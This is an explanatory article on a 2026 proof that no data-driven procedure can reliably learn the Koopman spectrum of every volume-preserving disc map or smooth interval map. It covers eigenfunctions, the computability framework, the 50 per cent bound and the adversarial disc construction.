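# The Cambridge and UC Santa Barbara proof that some systems cannot be learned from data

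## The study and the quantity it tries to learn

A dynamical system is a set of possible states together with a rule that gives the next state from the present one. The planets form such a system, with their positions and speeds as the state, and so does the atmosphere, whose state takes far more numbers to describe. For many systems nobody can write down the rule, so researchers try to learn the behaviour from recordings. In "Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails", published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, Matthew Colbrook, Igor Mezić and Alexei Stepanenko proved that for some classes of systems no learning procedure can do this reliably, however much data it gets.

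The proof concerns learning a system's spectrum, a set of complex numbers that records how the system's basic patterns grow, fade and repeat. It shows that, for two classes of fairly ordinary systems, volume-preserving motions of a disc and smooth maps of an interval, no procedure finds the spectrum of every member of either class. For any given procedure, the proof constructs an adversarial system that agrees with all the data the procedure reads but still makes it fail. Even a randomised procedure cannot guarantee a better than even chance of success across the whole class. The theorem rules out guarantees for a whole class, but a procedure may still do well on many of its members, and it is sometimes easy to design one that works for a single known system.

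The paper also gives a procedure that works for every system meeting two conditions. The system must keep volumes unchanged, as frictionless motion does, and a bound must be known beforehand on how far apart two nearby states can be after one step. The procedure converges to the system's spectrum and computes error bounds along the way. The researchers tested their methods on oscillators, a fluid flow and what the University of Cambridge describes as over 40 years of Arctic sea ice data.

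### From preprint to journal

The work took about two years to reach print. Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko posted a first version in July 2024 and had a reworked preprint by 2025, under the title *Adversarial Dynamical Systems Reveal Limits and Rules for Trustworthy Data-Driven Learning*. In it they presented their theorems as the first impossibility results for learning dynamical systems from data. Colbrook (2025), in *Adversarial Dynamics and the Boundaries of Data-Driven Koopman Spectral Computability*, a talk given on 28 August, listed that manuscript as under revision at *Nature Communications*. Colbrook (2026), in *When Do Koopman Methods Work?*, gave the same status on 30 April. The University of Cambridge announced the result on 14 July 2026.

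Colbrook, who works in Cambridge's Department of Applied Mathematics and Theoretical Physics, designed and proved the theorems and ran all the experiments, according to the contribution note in the 2025 preprint. Mezić, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, wrote the manuscript with him. Stepanenko, then also at Cambridge and now in industry, worked with both on the "transition lemmas", which make it possible to change a system drastically without changing the data already collected from it.

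### States, observables and the Koopman operator

A system has a state x and a rule F, and its state at step n + 1 is F applied to its state at step n. In the study, F is unknown. A learning procedure gets snapshot data, which are pairs of a state x and the next state, y = F(x). The pairs may come from one long recording or from many short ones.

An observable is a quantity that one can measure from the state, written as a function g. The temperature at one weather station is an observable of the atmosphere, and so is the average rainfall over France. The Koopman operator K turns an observable into its value one time step later:

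[Kg](x) = g(F(x)).

Kg is also an observable, and its value at the state x is the value of g after the system takes one step from x. If g is the temperature and one step is a day, then Kg is tomorrow's temperature, written as a function of today's weather. The American mathematician Bernard Koopman introduced the operator in 1931, and a year later he and John von Neumann used it to study systems without distinct frequencies.

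The operator is attractive because it is linear even when F is not. For example, the rule F(x) = 4x(1 − x) on the numbers between 0 and 1, a standard example of chaos, sends 1/4 to 3/4 and 1/2 to 1, so doubling the state does not double the outcome. But if we add two observables f and g, their sum one step later has the value f(F(x)) + g(F(x)), which is Kf + Kg evaluated at x. Similarly, multiplying an observable by a constant multiplies its later value by the same constant. This holds however nonlinear F is, because F only changes the state at which the observables are evaluated, while the adding and multiplying are done to their values.

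However, following even one measurement forward with K requires infinitely many observables, although the state is a single number. Under the same rule, the simplest observable, g(x) = x, becomes 4x − 4x² after one step and 16x − 80x² + 128x³ − 64x⁴ after two. The highest power doubles each time and reaches 1,024 at the tenth step. Colbrook describes this as trading a nonlinear problem in finitely many dimensions for a linear one in infinitely many. One can picture K as a matrix with infinitely many rows and columns.

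### A worked example: turning a circle

For one family of systems the whole calculation fits in a few lines. Let the state be a point on a circle, described by its angle x, and let the rule turn it by a fixed angle θ, so that F(x) = x + θ. For each whole number j, positive, negative or zero, consider the observable exp(ijx), where i is the square root of −1. For any angle a, the number exp(ia) is the point at angle a on the unit circle, the circle of radius 1 around zero in the complex plane. So exp(ijx) runs j times round the unit circle while the state goes round its own circle once. One step of the system gives

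K exp(ijx) = exp(ij(x + θ)) = exp(ijθ) · exp(ijx).

The operator has only multiplied the observable by the fixed number exp(ijθ). Such an observable is an eigenfunction of K, and the number is its eigenvalue, usually written λ. A Fourier series can express any observable on the circle with a finite average square as a sum of the functions exp(ijx), so K has no eigenvalues other than the numbers exp(ijθ).

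If θ is a half turn (π), then exp(ijπ) is 1 for even j and −1 for odd j, so the spectrum is {1, −1}. Every observable is then the sum of two parts. One part takes the same value at opposite points of the circle, so the half turn leaves it unchanged. The other takes values of opposite sign at those points, so it changes sign at each step. A quarter turn gives four eigenvalues, 1, i, −1 and −i, and a one-degree turn gives 360.

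When θ is an irrational multiple of π, however, the numbers exp(ijθ) never repeat, because a repetition would mean that some whole number of turns by θ adds up to a whole number of full circles. Since there are infinitely many of these points on the circle, some pair exp(ijθ) and exp(ikθ) must lie within any given distance of each other, however small. Rotating by (j − k)θ then moves a point by less than that distance, and repeating the rotation carries the point all the way around the circle without leaving a gap larger than one step. The eigenvalues therefore come arbitrarily close to every point of the unit circle.

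Most points of the circle are still not eigenvalues. But for any such point λ and any small distance ε, there is a j for which exp(ijθ) lies within ε of λ. K then multiplies exp(ijx) by λ with an error of size at most ε. The size of an observable is its root-mean-square value over the state space, so exp(ijx) has size 1. An observable of size 1 with this property is called an approximate eigenfunction. The proof uses the approximate point spectrum, here called the spectrum, which is the set of all λ for which ε can be made as small as one likes. A half turn has a spectrum of two points, but adding an irrational fraction of a turn, however small, makes the spectrum the entire unit circle, as it is for every irrational turn.

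### What an eigenvalue tells a forecaster

A forecaster who knows an eigenfunction of K and its eigenvalue λ can predict that observable by taking powers of λ. K multiplies the observable by λ at each step, so after n steps it has λⁿ times its starting value, whatever the initial state. The observable grows if the size of λ, its distance from zero, is greater than 1 and decays if it is less than 1. The angle of λ gives the frequency. In monthly data, an eigenvalue of size 1 and angle π/6 describes a pattern that repeats every twelve steps, which is a yearly cycle. An eigenvalue of 0.99 describes a pattern that fades without oscillating and loses half its strength in about 69 months. The product of these two eigenvalues describes a yearly cycle that fades at the same rate.

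Few quantities that people want to forecast are eigenfunctions, so forecasters write them as sums of eigenfunctions. Suppose a thermometer on the circle reads 10 + 3 cos x. This equals 10 + 1.5 exp(ix) + 1.5 exp(−ix), a sum of three eigenfunctions with eigenvalues 1, exp(iθ) and exp(−iθ). Multiplying each term by its eigenvalue to the power n and adding the results gives 10 + 3 cos(x + nθ), the exact reading n steps ahead. When the measurement is a map, such as the ice cover at every point of a grid, the coefficient of each eigenfunction is also a map. Researchers call this map a Koopman mode, and it shows where the eigenfunction's rhythm or trend is strong.

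This is much of the reason scientists in many fields want the spectrum. Climate researchers can use it to separate a long decline from the seasonal cycle on top of it, and to map each one. Engineers who study fluids use it to find the frequencies at which a flow oscillates and to see when regular motion gives way to turbulence. Neuroscientists have recordings of the brain but no governing equations, and the method doesn't require any. In control, where the aim is to steer a system such as a robot or a power grid, a linear description lets engineers use many established techniques. Colbrook and colleagues add a more geometric use. The contour lines of an approximate eigenfunction can mark off regions of the state space that behave independently over long times, or surfaces on which all states settle down at the same rate.

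### Motion without clean frequencies

Some systems are not sums of such rhythms. One example is a disc made of thin concentric rings, where each ring turns by its own angle at every step and the angle increases steadily with the radius. On a single ring, K multiplies exp(ijx) by a fixed number, as before, but that number differs slightly from ring to ring. An eigenfunction that varied around the rings would need one λ to fit them all, and any λ fits at most isolated rings, which have no area. The only exact eigenfunctions are therefore the quantities that are constant on every ring and so never change over time.

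There are, however, many approximate eigenfunctions. If exp(ijx) is confined to a narrow band of rings and scaled up to size 1, K nearly multiplies it by a single number, and the error shrinks as the band narrows. As the band moves across the disc, this number moves along the unit circle, and for large j it covers the whole circle. This is a continuous spectrum, an unbroken range of frequencies, none of which any observable follows exactly. A stripe of dye painted from the centre to the rim would wind into an ever tighter spiral, until an instrument of limited resolution detected only an even tint. The rings themselves move with perfect regularity, but a continuous spectrum more often comes from chaotic motion, in which tiny differences between starting states grow quickly. The University of Cambridge's announcement gives chaos as the typical case.

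The spectrum of this disc is the full unit circle, the same set of numbers as for the irrational turn. But every observable on the irrational turn is a sum of exact eigenfunctions, which keep their rhythms for ever. Mathematicians therefore do not count the turn as having a continuous spectrum, even though most points of its spectrum are not eigenvalues. Finding the spectrum is thus not enough to identify the kind of motion behind it.

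### How far an approximate eigenfunction can see

Approximate eigenfunctions are useful because their errors build up slowly, under a condition that many physical systems meet. Let g be an observable of size 1 with Kg = λg + e, where the error e has size at most ε. Applying K twice gives

K²g − λ²g = Ke + λe.

Suppose that |λ| is at most 1 and that K never enlarges an observable, meaning its norm is at most 1. Then each of the two terms on the right has size at most ε, so the total is at most 2ε. Every further step adds one more term of the same kind, so after n steps the error is at most nε. With ε = 0.01, the error after ten steps is at most 0.1, a tenth of the observable's size. Cutting ε to 0.001 keeps the error within 0.1 for a hundred steps.

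For the turning circle, the bound is close to the actual error. If λ lies on the unit circle at a distance of 0.01 from the true eigenvalue exp(ijθ), the forecast drifts out of phase by about 0.01 radians per step. The error is 0.09996 after ten steps, and after about 314 steps the forecast has the wrong sign.

The condition on the norm holds for every measure-preserving system, since moving the states around without changing volumes leaves the average square of an observable unchanged. Without this condition, the error bound can become too large to be useful. If K can enlarge observables by a factor of 1.5 and |λ| is still at most 1, the same argument allows the error after ten steps to reach 113 times ε, which for ε = 0.01 is more than the size of the observable. Even when the condition holds, the bound applies to the average error over states, so forecasts from individual starting points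 may be worse.

A computer can handle only finitely many observables, so the infinite matrix has to be cut down to a finite one, which can give the wrong spectrum. Colbrook illustrates this with an endless row of cells and an operator that moves the contents of every cell one place along. The spectrum of this shift is the whole unit circle. If only N cells are kept, the contents move off the end and nothing remains after N moves, so any eigenvalue λ of the shortened version must satisfy λᴺ = 0. Its only eigenvalue is therefore 0, and adding cells never brings it closer to the circle. Colbrook remarks that many Koopman operators are built from pieces like this shift.

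The failure comes from computing the eigenvalues of the shortened matrix. The standard method, extended dynamic mode decomposition (EDMD), relies on the eigenvalues of a finite matrix, and some of them may correspond to nothing in the real system. Finitely many cells are still enough to detect every point of the true spectrum, provided one looks for small errors under the full operator. For any λ on the unit circle, one can fill 20,000 neighbouring cells of the endless row with numbers of equal size, each λ times the one before. The shift multiplies this pattern by λ everywhere except at its two ends, which gives an error of ε = 0.01.

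## What counts as learning from unlimited data

EDMD fails on the shift, but another method might succeed. To prove that every method fails on some system, including methods not yet invented, Colbrook and colleagues had to define what a method is, what it may read and when it has succeeded. They took these definitions from a framework that mathematicians built to determine which properties of infinite matrices and similar objects a computer can approximate.

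In this framework, a computational problem consists of a class of systems, a quantity to compute, a measure of error in the output, and the data a procedure may read. Here the quantity is the spectrum, and a procedure must work for every system in the class, which might be all continuous, invertible, volume-preserving maps of the disc. Changing any of the four parts can change whether the problem is solvable. If a procedure could read F only on the left half of the disc, for example, two systems that differ only on the right half would give it identical data even if their spectra differed, making the task trivially impossible. The framework rules out such cases by requiring that at least one available reading differ whenever two systems in the class have different spectra.

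### An ideal measuring device

The readable data are values of F at an infinite list of points that is dense in the state space, so every region, however small, contains some of them. On the disc, the points with rational coordinates form such a list. The procedure picks a point from the list and a whole number n, and a measuring device returns a value within 2⁻ⁿ of F at that point. With n = 10, the error is below 0.001. The procedure can use any number of points, in any order.

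No laboratory has such a device. Real sensors have limited precision and often measure only part of the state, and climate researchers cannot choose the states in which they observe the atmosphere. But a procedure with the ideal device can ignore some of the data or blur them, so if every procedure fails with that device, every procedure also fails with poorer measurements. The proof for maps of the interval also covers procedures that receive exact values of F. Colbrook and colleagues add that the impossibility result still holds for smoother systems even when a procedure can also read the derivatives of F.

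The device's measurements may be off by any amount within the requested tolerance, and a procedure counts as successful only if it works for all such errors.

### The general algorithm

The proof covers every general algorithm. Such an algorithm reads finitely many values from each system and then produces an output. If another system would have given the same values, the algorithm must take the same readings there and produce the same output. It may use earlier values to decide where to measure next, or it may always read the same points. Sorg (2026), in *Foundational Analysis Of The Solvability Complexity Index*, calls the first kind adaptive-query and the second fixed-query.

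The definition places no restriction on how the algorithm turns its readings into an output. The algorithm may calculate with infinitely many decimal places, or solve in a single step a problem that no computer can solve. The definition therefore covers Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, and Blum–Shub–Smale machines, which do exact arithmetic with real numbers. It also covers neural networks, because the architecture, the training schedule and anything retained from earlier training on other data are part of the rule that turns readings into an output.

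A human analyst is covered too, as long as their conclusions depend only on the readings. An analyst who also knows, for instance, that the system is frictionless is working on a different problem with a smaller class of systems. Such extra knowledge can make a problem solvable, and the framework includes it explicitly in the definition of the class.

Ben-Artzi, Hansen and colleagues (2015), in *Can Everything Be Computed?*, had used the same definition for infinite matrices, where a reading is a single entry. They stressed that their impossibility results assume only that an algorithm reads a finite amount of information at each step.

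Such a broad definition suits impossibility proofs, because whatever a general algorithm cannot do, no real computer can do either. It is much less suitable for showing that something is possible. If the input is a single number that one exact reading reveals, a general algorithm can go straight to the answer by any rule, including one that no machine could carry out. Sorg shows that general algorithms can solve some yes/no questions without taking any limits, although no finite number of successive limits solves them under the usual standards of computability. Solving a problem in this sense therefore shows that the information is sufficient, but not that a computer can find the answer. For their positive results, Colbrook and colleagues generally use procedures that need only arithmetic and comparisons.

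### Converging with no false points and no missing ones

A finite number of readings will seldom give the spectrum exactly, so success means producing outputs that converge to it. A single-limit algorithm is a sequence of general algorithms, Γ₁, Γ₂, Γ₃ and so on, whose outputs for a system F should come arbitrarily close to its spectrum as the index n grows. The index can stand for the number of snapshots, the size of a neural network, the length of a simulation or all of these together. The algorithms need not be versions of the same program.

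This standard is lenient because the procedure has no deadline and does not have to report how close it is. It may be badly wrong for the first billion stages on one system and only the first ten on another, as long as it eventually converges on both.

Closeness here means a small Hausdorff distance. This is the larger of two distances: from the spectrum to the output point farthest from it, and from the output to the spectrum point farthest from it. A single false or missing point can therefore make the Hausdorff distance large, however accurate the other points are. For example, the half turn of a circle has the spectrum {1, −1}. The output {0.99, −0.98} is at distance 0.02 from this spectrum. Adding the false point 0.5 raises the distance to 0.5, because the nearest true point is 1. The output {1} contains no false points, but it is at distance 2 because it misses −1.

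A finite output can still approximate an infinite spectrum. If the spectrum is the whole unit circle, every point on it is within about 0.009 of one of 360 evenly spaced points. The shortened shift matrix has only the eigenvalue 0, which is at distance 1 from the circle however large the matrix is. Convergence in the Hausdorff distance thus rules out both false points that persist and parts of the spectrum that never appear.

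### The data fix the answer, yet no procedure finds it

All the readings together determine F, and with it the Koopman operator and its spectrum, so the impossibility does not come from missing information. Readings of increasing precision give the exact value of F at every listed point. Any other point x is a limit of listed points, and because F is continuous, its values at those points approach F(x).

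Learning can also fail because several models fit the same data. *When is a System Discoverable from Data?* (2025) shows that different equations can generate identical dynamics in some non-chaotic systems. The systems that Colbrook and colleagues study have no such ambiguity, but they are difficult to learn because a procedure has to produce each output after reading only finitely many values.

A simpler problem shows how this can prevent convergence. Ben-Artzi and colleagues consider infinite tables of zeros and ones and ask whether any column contains infinitely many ones. The simpler problem is to decide whether a single given column does. The complete column determines the answer. Suppose that some procedure converges to the right answer for every possible column. Because there are only two possible answers, the procedure must eventually give the right one and never change it again.

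If the column is all zeros, the procedure must output "no" at some stage, after reading finitely many entries. A second column matches the first down to the lowest entry read so far and has only ones below that. It contains infinitely many ones, so at some later stage the procedure must output "yes", again after reading finitely many entries. A third column matches the second far enough down to include every entry read so far and at least one of the ones, and has only zeros below that. The right answer for this column is "no", so the procedure must eventually return to "no".

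Repeating these steps without end produces a single column. At each chosen stage, the procedure reads the same entries as before and gives the same output, so it alternates between "no" and "yes" for ever. The column contains infinitely many ones, which makes "yes" the right answer, but the procedure never settles on it.

The proofs for the disc and the interval follow this pattern, with the unmeasured parts of the state space in place of the unread part of the column. Altering a map while keeping it in its class is much harder, however. The University of Cambridge writes that reliable solutions are sometimes impossible "even with infinite data". This is true in the sense that a procedure may read data forever, but it never has all the data when it produces an output. For these classes, taking several limits one after another does lead to the spectrum.

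### A guarantee for every system in the class

Every procedure fails on some system, but no single system makes every procedure fail. For example, a procedure that ignores the data and always outputs {1, −1} gives the correct spectrum for the half turn. It is also correct for the adversarial systems in the proof for the disc, because each is a distorted half turn with the same spectrum, although the particular procedure it was built to make fail does not converge to that spectrum. The constant procedure fails on other systems, such as the one in which nothing moves, whose spectrum is {1}.

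For any list of systems, even an endless one, some general algorithm can learn the spectrum of every system on it. The algorithm has the list and each system's spectrum built in. At stage n it reads F at the first n sample points to within 2⁻ⁿ and outputs the spectrum of the first system on the list that fits the readings. Any different system ahead of the true one differs from it at some sample point, so the readings eventually exclude it. Once all such systems are excluded, the output is exactly right.

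One can list all finite formulas in an agreed notation by length, so in principle this method covers every system whose rule fits in a formula. The impossibility theorem needs larger classes that no list can exhaust, such as all continuous, volume-preserving maps of the disc. The listing method is of little practical use, however, because a general algorithm may have infinitely many spectra built in, whereas a real computer would have to compute them from the formulas, which may not be possible.

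A guarantee for a whole class of systems must hold even in the worst case. Someone who knows only that a system belongs to the class cannot rule out the bad cases, and so has no guarantee. Colbrook and colleagues write that their adversarial systems are "not rare edge cases" and point out that they belong to well-studied classes, but a system can belong to a well-studied class without being common in it. The theorem assigns no probabilities to the systems, so it doesn't show how often a researcher would meet a bad one.

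### What the 50 per cent refers to

A randomised algorithm may toss a fair coin any number of times and use the results to determine what to read and output. Given the same readings and tosses, it must behave the same way. Coin tosses can reproduce the randomness in a neural network's starting weights or in the choice of measurement points, because digital computers can generate their random numbers from random bits.

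The theorem states that for every sequence of randomised algorithms Γ₁, Γ₂, Γ₃ and so on,

inf P(Γₙ(F) converges to the spectrum of F) ≤ 1/2,

where P is the probability over the coin tosses and the infimum, the greatest lower bound, runs over all systems F in the class. So for any level above one half, such as 51 per cent, the class contains a system on which the procedure converges with a probability below that level. An algorithm without coins either converges on a given system or does not, so each of its probabilities is 0 or 1. The bound then means that it is certain to fail on at least one system.

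The figure is a probability over coin tosses for a fixed system, not the share of systems that are learnable or the share of answers a procedure gets right. For example, a procedure could answer a yes/no question by tossing a coin once at the start and giving the same answer at every stage. Its answers are then either all right or all wrong, so it converges to the truth with probability exactly 1/2, whatever the system. A procedure that tosses the coin again at every stage gets about half its answers right, but the probability that it ever settles on one answer is zero.

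The University's announcement describes the best an algorithm can do as "50/50". This is a fair description of the best possible guarantee for a yes/no question of this kind, but it can easily suggest that every attempt on every system is a coin toss. The main text of the paper also says that the probability of convergence cannot exceed 50 per cent, without repeating that this limit applies to the class as a whole. For a single system, the probability can be 100 per cent, as the constant procedure shows.

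If no procedure without coin tosses can settle a yes/no question correctly for every input, no randomised procedure can guarantee a success probability above one half. Suppose a randomised procedure settled on the right answer with some fixed probability above one half, such as 60 per cent, for every input. At every stage from some point on, more than half of all possible coin sequences would give the right answer. A procedure without coins could then go through the possible tosses and output the majority answer. It would need only finitely many readings and tosses at each stage, because these cover all but a negligible share of the outcomes. This procedure would settle on the right answer for every input, which contradicts the assumption that none can.

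Problems about spectra have more than two possible answers, so guessing by coin toss does not automatically succeed half the time. The theorem sets an upper limit of 1/2 and does not claim that any procedure reaches it. The proof for the disc still uses a yes/no test, which is whether the output has a point within distance 1 of the number i. The unit circle passes because it contains i, and {1, −1} fails because both its points are about 1.41 away from i.

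Pitt (1984), in *Characterization of Probabilistic Inference*, studied machines that identify a function from examples of its inputs and outputs. Lowering the required probability of success from 1 to 1/2 makes new families of functions learnable, and so does each further step from 1/n to 1/(n + 1). An example of the first step is a pair of families that each have a reliable learner, when no single learner is reliable on both. A machine that tosses a coin at the start to choose between the two learners picks the right one half the time.

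The limit depends on the task. *The extended Smale's 9th problem* (2021) concerns algorithms that must compute a solution to a fixed number of correct digits. No randomised algorithm that always halts can guarantee a success probability above 1/2 there either. If the algorithm is allowed to run for ever on some coin sequences without producing an output, the limit rises to 2/3, and an algorithm exists that reaches it. Colbrook and colleagues also allow their randomised algorithms to run for ever, but the limit for Koopman spectra is still 1/2.

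## The first obstacle: not knowing when there is enough data

To learn how the Koopman operator K acts on an observable g, a procedure compares Kg with other observables by multiplying it by each one and averaging the product over all states. With finite data, the procedure can only estimate these averages, and at some point it must treat the estimates as good enough. Colbrook and colleagues identify two obstacles to learning the spectrum, and they label the difficulty of telling when there are enough data C1. They prove that no procedure can overcome it for every continuous, invertible, volume-preserving map of the disc.

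### Averages without a deadline

Running averages show the difficulty in its simplest form. If e(n) is a system's energy at step n and Γₙ is the average of the first n values, each new measurement updates the average as follows:

Γₙ₊₁ = n/(n + 1) · Γₙ + e(n + 1)/(n + 1).

Suppose the system is ergodic, meaning that one long recording spends time in each part of the state space in proportion to its volume. Birkhoff's ergodic theorem then guarantees that Γₙ converges to the average over the whole state space, from almost every starting state. But the theorem does not bound the number of steps this takes.

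The turning circle shows how slowly a time average can converge. If each step turns the circle by an irrational angle of about a millionth of a full turn, and we measure cos x starting at x = 0, the true average is 0. After 100,000 steps the state has covered only a tenth of the circle, and the running average is still about 0.94. Smaller angles require more steps, so no fixed number of steps is enough for every ergodic system. Convergence rates are known for some strongly mixing systems, but time averages in general can converge arbitrarily slowly, as Colbrook and colleagues point out, citing Ulrich Krengel's monograph on ergodic theorems.

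A researcher could at least notice the problem with the slow circle, because the recording misses most of the circle. In the proof for the disc, the procedure can read F at any point, so it can avoid large gaps, but the readings don't determine how F behaves between them.

### The half turn and the twisted map

The proof, which is that of Theorem 2.6 in the paper's supplement, uses two kinds of map. The half turn moves the point at radius r and angle θ to radius r and angle θ + π. Its spectrum is {1, −1}, as on the circle. The twisted map adds an angle that depends on the radius:

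(r, θ) → (r, θ + π + φ(r)).

Here φ is a smooth function that is zero near the centre and the rim and rises to 1 radian (about 57 degrees) in between. Each ring turns rigidly, so the map preserves area.

The twisted map has the whole unit circle as its spectrum, like the disc whose rings turn by steadily increasing angles. This would still be true if the largest twist were a millionth of a radian.

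Suppose some randomised procedure converges with probability at least 60 per cent on every map in the class. Any other figure above 50 would also work. The procedure now receives readings of the twisted map. The number i is in this map's spectrum, so whenever the procedure converges, its outputs must from some stage on contain a point within distance 1 of i. So at some stage n₁, the output contains such a point with probability at least 55 per cent.

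The procedure may read different points depending on its coin tosses. However, for all but a small share of the coin sequences, a large enough finite set contains every reading the procedure uses. One can choose the set so that, with a probability of at least 52.5 per cent, the procedure uses only readings from it and outputs a point within 1 of i.

### A half turn in disguise

The next step is to find a map that fits all these readings but has the spectrum {1, −1}. Call the measured points x₁, …, x_N and the recorded next states y₁, …, y_N. The new map F₁ has the form

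F₁ = H⁻¹ ∘ F₀ ∘ H,

where F₀ is the half turn and H is a deformation of the disc. F₁ first deforms the disc, then makes a half turn, then undoes the deformation. H is continuous, invertible and area-preserving, and it moves nothing outside a ring-shaped region that contains the readings.

Two steps of F₁ return every state to where it started, however much H bends the disc, because two half turns make a full turn. K² therefore leaves every observable unchanged. If K multiplies g by λ up to a small error, then K² multiplies g by λ² up to a small error, so λ² must be 1. Both 1 and −1 occur, as they do for the plain half turn.

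Lemma 2.7 in the supplement shows that a suitable H exists. The construction starts with nested closed curves around the centre, like contour lines around a summit, with each x_j on the same curve as its y_j and different pairs on different curves. A 1935 theorem by A. B. Brown and M. Halperin provides an area-preserving deformation H that turns such curves into concentric circles. Each x_j must also end up exactly opposite its y_j. Since H preserves area, this happens when the stretch from x_j to y_j contains half the area of a thin strip along the curve. Widening or narrowing the gap between neighbouring curves on that stretch gives the right share, and one can do this for each pair separately. The half turn then carries H(x_j) to H(y_j), and undoing H gives y_j.

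The lemma requires every recorded next state to differ from every measured point. If y₁ equaled x₂, for example, F₁ would have to send x₂ back to x₁, whatever the reading at x₂. Because the measuring device has a tolerance of 2⁻ⁿ, the proof can use readings of the twisted map that differ from one another and from every measured point.

It also picks readings whose errors are at most half the tolerance. At each measured point, F₁ equals the most precise reading there. A coarser reading with n = 10, for instance, has a tolerance of 1/1024, so it is within 1/2048 of the twisted map's true value. The most precise reading is also within 1/2048 of that value, so the two readings are at most 1/1024 apart. Every reading is therefore a valid measurement of both maps.

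Given the same readings and the same coin tosses, the procedure behaves the same way. So at stage n₁ it outputs a point within 1 of i for F₁ too, with probability at least 52.5 per cent. That output is wrong for F₁, but the procedure might correct it at a later stage by reading more points.

### Repeating the step in smaller discs

To prevent a lasting correction, the proof repeats the step closer to the centre. The readings used at stage n₁ all lie outside some small disc around the centre, except any at the centre itself, which all these maps leave fixed. Inside this small disc, F₁ is still the plain half turn. The proof then adds a shrunken copy of the twist there, in a disc of radius less than 1/2, and leaves the rest of F₁ unchanged.

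The spectrum of this new map is again the whole unit circle. The small disc's area doesn't affect this, because an observable confined to a few of the disc's rings can be scaled up to size 1. If the procedure converges on this map with a probability of at least 60 per cent, it must output a point near i at some later stage n₂ with a probability above one half. By then it has used only finitely many readings, so the lemma, applied inside the small disc, gives a disguised half turn F₂ that fits them all. F₂ equals F₁ outside the small disc, so the readings from stage n₁ remain valid and still lead to the same wrong output.

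The next twist goes into a disc of radius less than 1/3, the one after that into a disc of radius less than 1/4, and so on. At any point other than the centre, the map stops changing after finitely many rounds, so the construction has a limit F. F is continuous at the centre because it maps each of the small discs to itself. It preserves area, and applying it twice returns every state to its starting point. F is therefore a half turn in different coordinates, with spectrum {1, −1}.

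Both points of this spectrum are √2 away from i. Yet at each of the stages n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on, the procedure has at least a 52.5 per cent probability of outputting a point within 1 of i.

If the procedure converges on F, then after some stage its outputs never again contain a point within 1 of i. But the output at stage n_k contains such a point with a probability of at least 52.5 per cent, so the probability that no output from n_k onwards contains one is at most 47.5 per cent. This holds for every k, so the probability of convergence on F is also at most 47.5 per cent, which contradicts the assumption that it is at least 60 per cent.

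The same reasoning explains the bound of one half. If a procedure converges with probability at least p on every map, then at the chosen stages its output is near i with probability arbitrarily close to p. It therefore converges on F with probability at most 1 − p. So p is at most 1 − p, and hence at most one half. A procedure without coin tosses gives outputs near i at all the chosen stages, so it is certain to fail on F.

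The theorem also covers the easier task of finding every λ that has an approximate eigenfunction with error at most some fixed ε. Colbrook presented the disc result in this form in the 2025 talk.

### A map built for one procedure

F depends on the procedure because the procedure's readings determine where each deformation and each new twist goes. A procedure that reads different points, or reads them more precisely, leads to a different map. But F is one map that does not change while the procedure runs, and the procedure would fail on it in the same way every time, apart from the effect of the coin tosses.

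Knowing F therefore doesn't help in designing a procedure that works for the whole class. Adding a rule that recognises F and outputs {1, −1} would create a new procedure, and the same construction would give another map on which the new procedure fails.

For some procedures the construction ends early. For example, a procedure that always outputs {1, −1} fails on the first twisted map, so no disguise is needed. In general, either the procedure fails on one of the twisted maps, or the construction continues forever and the procedure fails on the limit.

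### Steeper and steeper towards the centre

A disguised half turn can match the twisted map at many points only by varying sharply between them. Suppose x is a measured point at radius 1/2, where the twist is largest, at 1 radian. Two steps of the twisted map move x once around the centre and 2 radians further, to a point 0.84 away from x. The disguised half turn sends x to the recorded state y, then sends y back to x.

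If another measured point lies within 0.01 of y, the twisted map sends it close to where x lands after two steps, and the disguised half turn has to match this reading. The disguised half turn therefore sends two states that are at most 0.01 apart to places more than 0.8 apart. Its steepness, the largest factor by which one step stretches the distance between two states, is more than 80. With readings ten times as dense, the steepness is more than 800.

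Shrinking the whole picture into a smaller disc does not change the steepness of F, because distances before and after the step shrink by the same factor. The steepness depends on how densely the procedure reads data relative to the size of the disc. If it reads ever more densely in successive discs, F becomes steeper without limit towards the centre. F is still continuous at the centre, just as the square root is continuous at 0 although its graph is infinitely steep there.

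A known limit on the steepness therefore blocks the construction. If no step stretches distances by more than a factor of 3, and every state has a reading within 0.001 of it, then the readings determine F to within 0.003 everywhere on the disc, apart from their own errors. The procedure can then bound the error of every average it needs, so it can tell when it has enough data for a given dictionary, the finite list of observables it works with. Colbrook and colleagues prove that, for any known bound on the steepness, a single-limit algorithm finds the spectrum of every map in the class. More generally, a known modulus of continuity is enough. In their theorem, the bound on steepness is the added assumption that makes the task solvable. One passage in their main text instead pairs the first obstacle with the requirement that a system preserve volume, but every map in the disc class already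 does so.

Without such a bound, the spectrum can still be reached by taking two limits in order. The first keeps the dictionary fixed at N observables and lets the number of snapshots M go to infinity, which makes the averages exact. The second lets N go to infinity. Colbrook and colleagues conclude that no universal rule for choosing N from M guarantees convergence when both grow together.

In the supplement's version of the disc result, the system is smooth everywhere except at the centre, so Colbrook's description of the result in the talk as holding "even for smooth 'nice' systems" needs that qualification. If a map is smooth at the centre as well, its steepness is finite, and a single-limit algorithm can succeed even if nobody knows the value. At stage n, the algorithm uses n as an upper bound on the steepness, which is correct from some stage on. It therefore converges, but it cannot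 give a reliable error bound because it cannot detect whether it has reached that stage.

### Certifying what is there but not what is missing

Even with a known bound on the steepness, no procedure can have complete error control. Complete error control is a guarantee that the output at every stage n is within 2⁻ⁿ of the spectrum in the Hausdorff distance, which accounts for both false and missing points. The proof compares two very similar maps.

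One is the identity map, which leaves every state where it is and has the spectrum {1}. Suppose a procedure guarantees an error of at most 1/2 at its first stage. On the identity map it reads finitely many points, so some small disc around the centre contains none of them, except perhaps the centre itself. The other map turns the rings inside this disc by a tiny angle and leaves everything else in place. The angle rises from zero and falls back to zero as the radius grows. If it is small enough, the steepness stays below any given bound greater than 1.

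Both maps give exactly the same readings, so the procedure produces the same output for both. But the spectrum of the slightly twisted map is the whole unit circle, which contains −1 and is therefore at Hausdorff distance 2 from the identity's spectrum, {1}. No output can be within 1/2 of both spectra. For a randomised procedure, the chances of being right about the identity and about the twisted map add up to at most 1, apart from rare coin sequences that lead to further readings, so at least one of these chances is no greater than about one half.

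A procedure can still converge, because it will eventually detect any twist if it keeps reading data, but it can never rule out a smaller twist that it has not yet detected. A twist in a disc of radius 0.001 affects only a millionth of the area, but it changes the spectrum from one point to an entire circle. Someone who only wants to forecast the next state would hardly notice the twist, because the forecast "nothing moves" is exactly right outside that disc.

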